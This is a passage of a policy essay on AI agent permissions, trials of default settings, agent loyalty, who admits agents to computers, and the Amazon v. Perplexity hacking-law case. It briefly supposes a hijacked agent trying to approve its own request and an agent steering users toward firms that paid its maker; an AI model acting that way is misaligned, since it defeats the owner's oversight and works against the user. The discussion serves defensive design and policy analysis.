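Most owners will probably keep an agent's default settings, so a trial should test those settings on people who haven't changed them. Participants should use the agent for their ordinary errands for several weeks, because a short session can't show whether they still read the fiftieth permission prompt or remember to remove access they no longer need.

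Testers could randomly assign people to the proposed default, to prompts for every action, or to automatic review. As in Anthropic's experiment, they could then mix harmless simulations of dangerous actions into routine requests. The simulations could include actions the permissions should stop, such as an attempt to forward private contracts, a purchase nobody requested, or a payment to the wrong account.

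The results should include the number of harmful actions that would have gone ahead, the number of errands completed, and the total time participants spent on permissions, including setup. A default that blocks nearly everything would prevent most harmful actions, but few errands would get done. Counting only prompts would leave out the time people spend writing rules and would not distinguish a careful decision from a reflexive click.

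The size of the trial depends on the required level of safety. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 100 harmful attempts gets through, testers would need about 300 varied, independent attempts without a failure. Anthropic's reviewer, which caught 89% of dangerous commands, would fall well short of that standard. If a few people accounted for most of the attempts, testers would need more attempts, because one careful owner's decisions don't show how others would behave.

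Testers should also revoke permissions partway through and then reopen old sessions, where Cowork retained access. They should let a hijacked agent try to approve its own request on the screen. Both tests can use the real software, and neither depends on a participant's attention.

For the invoice task, one default worth testing would let the agent search the mailbox and read a contract chosen by the owner, but block it from sending the contents of either elsewhere. Before each payment, the computer would ask the owner one question in a window the agent can't operate, showing the amount, the account number and whether that number matches the contract. Testers could include some forged invoices and count how many owners refuse to pay them. Owners who see one question a week may read it more carefully than owners who have clicked through fifty that afternoon.

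## Whose interests the agent serves, and who decides which agents are admitted

A confirmation window that the agent can't operate protects the owner from a stranger who has hijacked the agent, but it does little if the agent's own maker misuses it. Suppose the owner asks the agent whether another firm would charge less than the current supplier. The agent names three firms, all of which have paid its maker for the recommendation. Nobody has injected malicious instructions, and the agent has stayed within its permissions. The owner reads the confirmation window carefully and still approves a contract with a firm that isn't the cheapest.

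An agent that is secure against outsiders may still be disloyal to its user if its maker misuses it. For example, it could resist every prompt injection but recommend firms that its maker favors. Loyalty is also harder to test than security, because one bad recommendation looks like an ordinary mistake. The W3C lists loyalty among a user agent's duties, but a company can say it accepts that duty and then ignore it.

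### The browser as a collective bargain

In his April 2026 essay, *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, Nottingham writes that people could once assume fairly safely that a computer did what its owner told it to do, because it worked locally. People called software that did otherwise malware. Connected devices have broken that assumption. His examples include televisions that spy on viewers and carmakers that share detailed information with insurers. He also accuses Microsoft of quietly changing its new Outlook mail program to send the passwords for people's other mail servers to Microsoft's cloud. The Outlook example matters here because the argument for trusting agents relies on people's trust in mail clients.

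Nottingham attributes the browser's better record to a form of collective bargaining. One visitor has almost no leverage over a large website. If visitors had to negotiate with each site over what it could do on their computers, they would give up from exhaustion, and he considers cookie banners proof of this. Browser makers instead settle the terms once, for all their users, by working out compromises with websites in public through standards bodies such as the W3C. Sites also benefit, because they can predict how their pages will look and learn something about how people use them. Users who dislike one browser's choices can switch to another.

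AI agents have no comparable role. Nobody has agreed on what an agent does and doesn't do, so its owner has little assurance that it works for them, and website operators can't tell whether it will use their data once or store and republish it. Nottingham expects agents to thrive inside companies anyway, because contracts will regulate what the agents do. He is more doubtful about agents that strangers write for the general public.

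He argues that confinement doesn't solve this because "sandboxing isn't bargaining." A sandbox enforces limits, but each owner still has to negotiate those limits with each agent. If every agent can ask for intrusive permissions, he says, the requests will wear people down until they agree. Anthropic's experiment, in which most paid testers approved a dangerous command, suggests he is right about this. A collective rule would prevent some requests altogether, for example by forbidding any agent to ask for the full contents of a password manager, whatever reason it gives.

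### When browsers failed their users

Nottingham concedes that browsers have failed their users. Google stored data from people's use of Chrome's private browsing mode, and browser makers still disagree about tracking and about software that restricts copying.

The Chrome example counts against his theory because open standards and rival browsers both existed at the time. Standards mostly govern what a website can do to its visitors, and put far fewer limits on what a browser's maker does with the data it collects. Competition didn't prevent the problem either, since people can only leave a browser over conduct they know about. An agent's maker could hide more than Google did, including the reasons behind a recommendation.

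Cookie banners also support his case less than he suggests. They appear inside browsers, which are supposed to spare people this kind of negotiation. Browser makers agreed that no site should read a visitor's disk, and that protection has held up well. They never reached the same agreement on tracking, and the maker of the most popular browser also sells advertising. An agreement among agent makers would probably also be weakest where it affects the makers' own income.

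A more modest version of Nottingham's argument still holds. Using even a flawed browser is far better than installing a program from every company a person deals with. But standards and competition would not be enough without someone who can inspect what an agent's maker does. Nottingham himself thinks a defined role for agents would make them easier for regulators to understand.

Inspecting an agent is harder than inspecting a browser. In the W3C discussion of November 2025, Nottingham observed that people trust browsers to act for them, but browsers are deterministic as long as the vendor doesn't quietly update them against the user's interest. An inspector can therefore expect the same result from the same page. With an agent, the inspector would have to repeat a request many times, changing only which supplier pays the agent's maker, and check whether the recommendations shift. The inspector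 can do this without reading the model's code, but needs to know who pays the maker.

### Standards for an immature technology

An obvious objection to Nottingham's proposal is that nobody knows yet what agents will be good for, so a standard written in 2026 could fix today's designs in place and shut out better ones. A chair of the W3C discussion called it "very early" and did not want to dictate a direction. Nottingham accepts much of this, writing that defining the role means constraining AI while everyone is still exploring it, and that the balance between interests is easy to get wrong. He guesses that this is one reason Apple has taken so long to improve Siri. But he argues that leaving everything open has a drawback too, because most people don't understand what their computers are doing and an unconstrained agent gives them nothing to rely on.

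The history of permission standards suggests a different danger, that the standard will never be finished. *Trust in Apps, Docs, and Messages* lists a W3C working group in 2009 and workshops in 2014, 2018 and 2022 that were each meant to solve the problem of giving web content more powerful permissions. It also lists BONDI, an industry project that has left almost no trace. Meanwhile, people get used to how existing products behave. OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default, and this is already a kind of standard for its users.

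The objection is strongest against detailed rules, such as a fixed list of tools or a required way of dividing an agent into components. It is much weaker against rules that require makers to disclose paid recommendations, or to let owners take their settings and the agent's saved notes to a competitor, because these rules don't depend on how models develop. Standards bodies could start with such rules about makers' conduct and leave the technical design for later.

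### A local program with a remote model

Running an agent on its owner's computer may make it more loyal to the owner, but how much depends on where the model runs. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet, Perplexity's browser, runs on the user's machine like any other browser. When the user asks its Assistant to find a product, however, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity says that login details stay on the user's computer, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), but the instructions about where to click still come from the company.

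| | Model on the provider's servers | Model on the owner's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives what the agent reads | The provider | Nobody else, unless the agent program sends it out |
| Who can change the model | The provider, at any time | Whoever controls updates on the computer |
| Who trained its preferences | The model's developer | The model's developer |
| Can an inspector test the same version again? | Only if the provider keeps it available | Yes, with a saved copy |

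A participant in the W3C discussion suggested that models running on people's own devices might serve the user instead of the corporation that controls the model, but added that this wouldn't help against marketing and manipulation. A model that had learned to favour one shop would still favour it on the owner's computer. The main gain from running the model locally is that its maker can't see what tasks the owner gives it or change its behaviour without an update.

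### Who admits an agent to the computer

Somebody has to decide whether an agent is trustworthy enough to run with access to personal data. There are four main candidates.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system vendor | Can enforce the decision on every machine and block a malicious agent quickly | May sell a competing agent |
| Employer | Owns the data at risk and can hold suppliers to a contract | Protects the company, whose interests can differ from the employee's |
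| Open standard | No single company controls the criteria | Slow to write, and someone still has to check that agents comply |
| User alone | Free to choose any agent, including one they wrote | Has little expertise and no bargaining power |

On phones, the operating-system vendor already has most of the power to decide which agents are admitted. *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* contrasts browsers with iOS and Android, where a single corporation makes all the decisions out of public view. App stores review programs before offering them, but according to *Trust in Apps, Docs, and Messages*, the reviewers work from a biased idea of what counts as a threat.

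Windows lets the user decide which agents to admit on a home computer, but Microsoft has been giving employers more control over work computers. In May 2026, it made Agent 365, its service for managing AI agents, generally available and previewed tools for finding agents on company machines, starting with OpenClaw (Microsoft, 2026). Petri's *Microsoft Agent 365 Adds New Tools to Discover and Govern AI Agents* says that IT staff could see where OpenClaw was installed, monitor its use and block unauthorised ways of running it. Thurrott's *Microsoft Agent 365 Platform Goes Out of Preview* quotes Microsoft describing one such control as "blocking unmanaged agents".

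In October, Microsoft announced support for 35 more types of local agent, bringing the total to 60. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) reports that the system looks at observed activity as well as installed programs. This should catch an agent that an employee runs without installing, but it also means the company is watching what employees run. In the same announcement, Microsoft described controls that would change an agent's permissions during a task. For example, if an agent read something suspicious, the company could let it keep reading data but stop it from changing any. Company rules and the employee's own access would set the upper limit on the agent's permissions.

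Microsoft presented the combined system at its Ignite conference on 17 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), administrators can find 60 types of agent on Windows devices, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. They can then restrict unapproved agents and protect approved ones through Intune and Microsoft Execution Containers, which are sandboxes built for agents. Microsoft says the list is growing to 65 types.

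An employer has good reasons to want control over the agents on work laptops. An employee who installs one may expose their own data and that of customers who never agreed to it. The employer's control is harder to justify when it serves the company against the employee. For example, an agent might help an employee prepare a complaint about unpaid overtime, and the employer could block the agent or read its records, so that employee needs an agent on their own computer.

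Microsoft's position is more delicate because it supplies the operating system, the detection tool and some of the agents, including GitHub Copilot, which competes with Claude Code and Codex. These reports contain no evidence that Microsoft has used the controls to favour Copilot. Administrators can detect Copilot too, and each customer's administrators decide what to block. But Microsoft chooses which agents the tool recognises and how it presents them. If cautious administrators block everything the tool doesn't recognise, a small developer's agent could disappear from many offices without anyone judging it unsafe.

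Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, addresses this kind of conflict. It requires the operators of designated operating systems to give other companies free access to the features that their own services use. The European Commission designated iOS, Android and Windows in 2023. Operators may still take measures to protect the integrity of the system if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified. A dispute over agents would probably be about whether that exception applies. A vendor that lets its own agent read the screen but blocks a rival's would have to justify the difference, and the risk of prompt injection would be a poor justification if its own agent were equally vulnerable.

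The vendor is therefore the natural party to enforce a decision about which agents to admit, but it is poorly suited to making that decision alone. Browsers partly solve this problem because they are defined by public standards that no single operating system maker owns. At Ignite, Microsoft announced an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations to write open standards for checking what AI systems actually do. ThreatRoundup notes that the initiative is only a promise for now.

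### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent admitted to its owner's computer may still be refused by someone else's service. The best-known dispute about this began when Perplexity's Comet started shopping in customers' Amazon accounts. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's allegations. Amazon says it put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon also says it told Perplexity's chief executive twice in September that the access was unauthorised.

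On 31 October, Kaba (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It objected that Comet didn't identify itself as an agent and kept entering accounts after Amazon told Perplexity to stop.

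Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity also argued that its own computers never entered Amazon's systems and that the Assistant acted at the customer's direction. It compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that an agent does much more than passively display a page, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper.

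On 9 March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. She relied on an earlier case in which Facebook sued Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. The appeals court soon put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

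Several outside groups supported Perplexity. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, signed EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned in a separate brief that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research that depend on automated tools. The institute describes that brief in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

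The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

1. The CFAA punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, which means gaining entry to it.
2. The browser on the customer's machine requests Amazon's pages. The Assistant then analyses the pages and exchanges information with Perplexity's servers, which never contact Amazon's servers directly.
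3. The Assistant can't be the one gaining entry, because it is a tool and the law applies to persons.
4. The customer is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. They found Amazon's evidence of lasting harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

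The decision treats Comet much as its defenders do, as its user's tool. But the judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win under the two hacking laws. Cooley notes that an agent could still lead to liability if it had more autonomy or if its maker's servers contacted the website directly. The second condition might cover an agent that uses a browser in its maker's data centre, as ChatGPT's agent mode does. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the ruling to encourage companies to build agents that work through people's own browsers and devices.

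Whether an agent runs locally thus matters more for liability under the hacking laws than for the agent's loyalty to its user. The court treated the customer as the one entering Amazon's site, even though Perplexity's servers chose the next click. That may be the right reading of a law against hacking, but it doesn't assure customers that the choice was made in their interest.

### The customer's permission and the shop's terms

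The appeals court decided that Perplexity wasn't the party entering Amazon's computers, so the court didn't have to decide under the hacking laws whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a guest post on Goldman's blog.

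Amazon soon turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon told people who sent Muse to shop there that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depended on how Comet communicates, so a different account of the facts could matter a great deal.

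An owner's permission on their own computer can't resolve this dispute, because the owner can delegate only the rights they have in the account, and the contract partly defines those rights. A Windows setting can let an agent use a signed-in browser session, but it can't change Amazon's conditions. Winning under the hacking laws may leave the customer more exposed. In his comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon could bring claims directly against the customer if the customer is the one who enters the site. He fears that ordinary people would have to check many contract terms before visiting a site, but he also accepts that server operators need some power to keep attackers out.

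Amazon argues that shopping agents should respect a service's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. It also says that Muse, Meta's agent, doesn't identify itself and seems to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. If Amazon is right about the login details, a shop has a fair complaint, because it may have to deal with the fraud if someone steals them.

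The comparison with delivery apps is less persuasive because Amazon has agents of its own. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported that in May Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping, an assistant built into its app and website. Its "Buy For Me" feature lets people shop from other brands within Amazon's app. Retail Media Breakfast Club's *Amazon Wants Your Store Open*, a podcast about retail advertising, criticizes Amazon for treating the customer's permission as sufficient for its own agent but not for anyone else's. A customer who can use only the shop's agent gets help from a program whose maker profits from the sale.

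Requiring agents to identify themselves could cost their owners money. A participant in the W3C discussion who works for a publisher asked why a site wouldn't charge agents a different price, and admitted having good reason to give people with agents a bad experience. Another participant imagined a shop that marks its real price as "unsafe" for agents and offers them a higher "safe" one. An agent could avoid this by concealing that it is an agent, but the shop would then have the same complaint that Amazon took to court.

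It would be fairer if the agent identified itself and the service offered it the same prices and functions as a person. Nottingham has this kind of bargain in mind, and no single customer could get it from Amazon. Owners could accept identification more easily at a bank, where they often want an agent to be treated differently from a person. If the bank knew that an agent was submitting the invoice payment, it could apply a lower limit or hold the money for a day if the payee was new.
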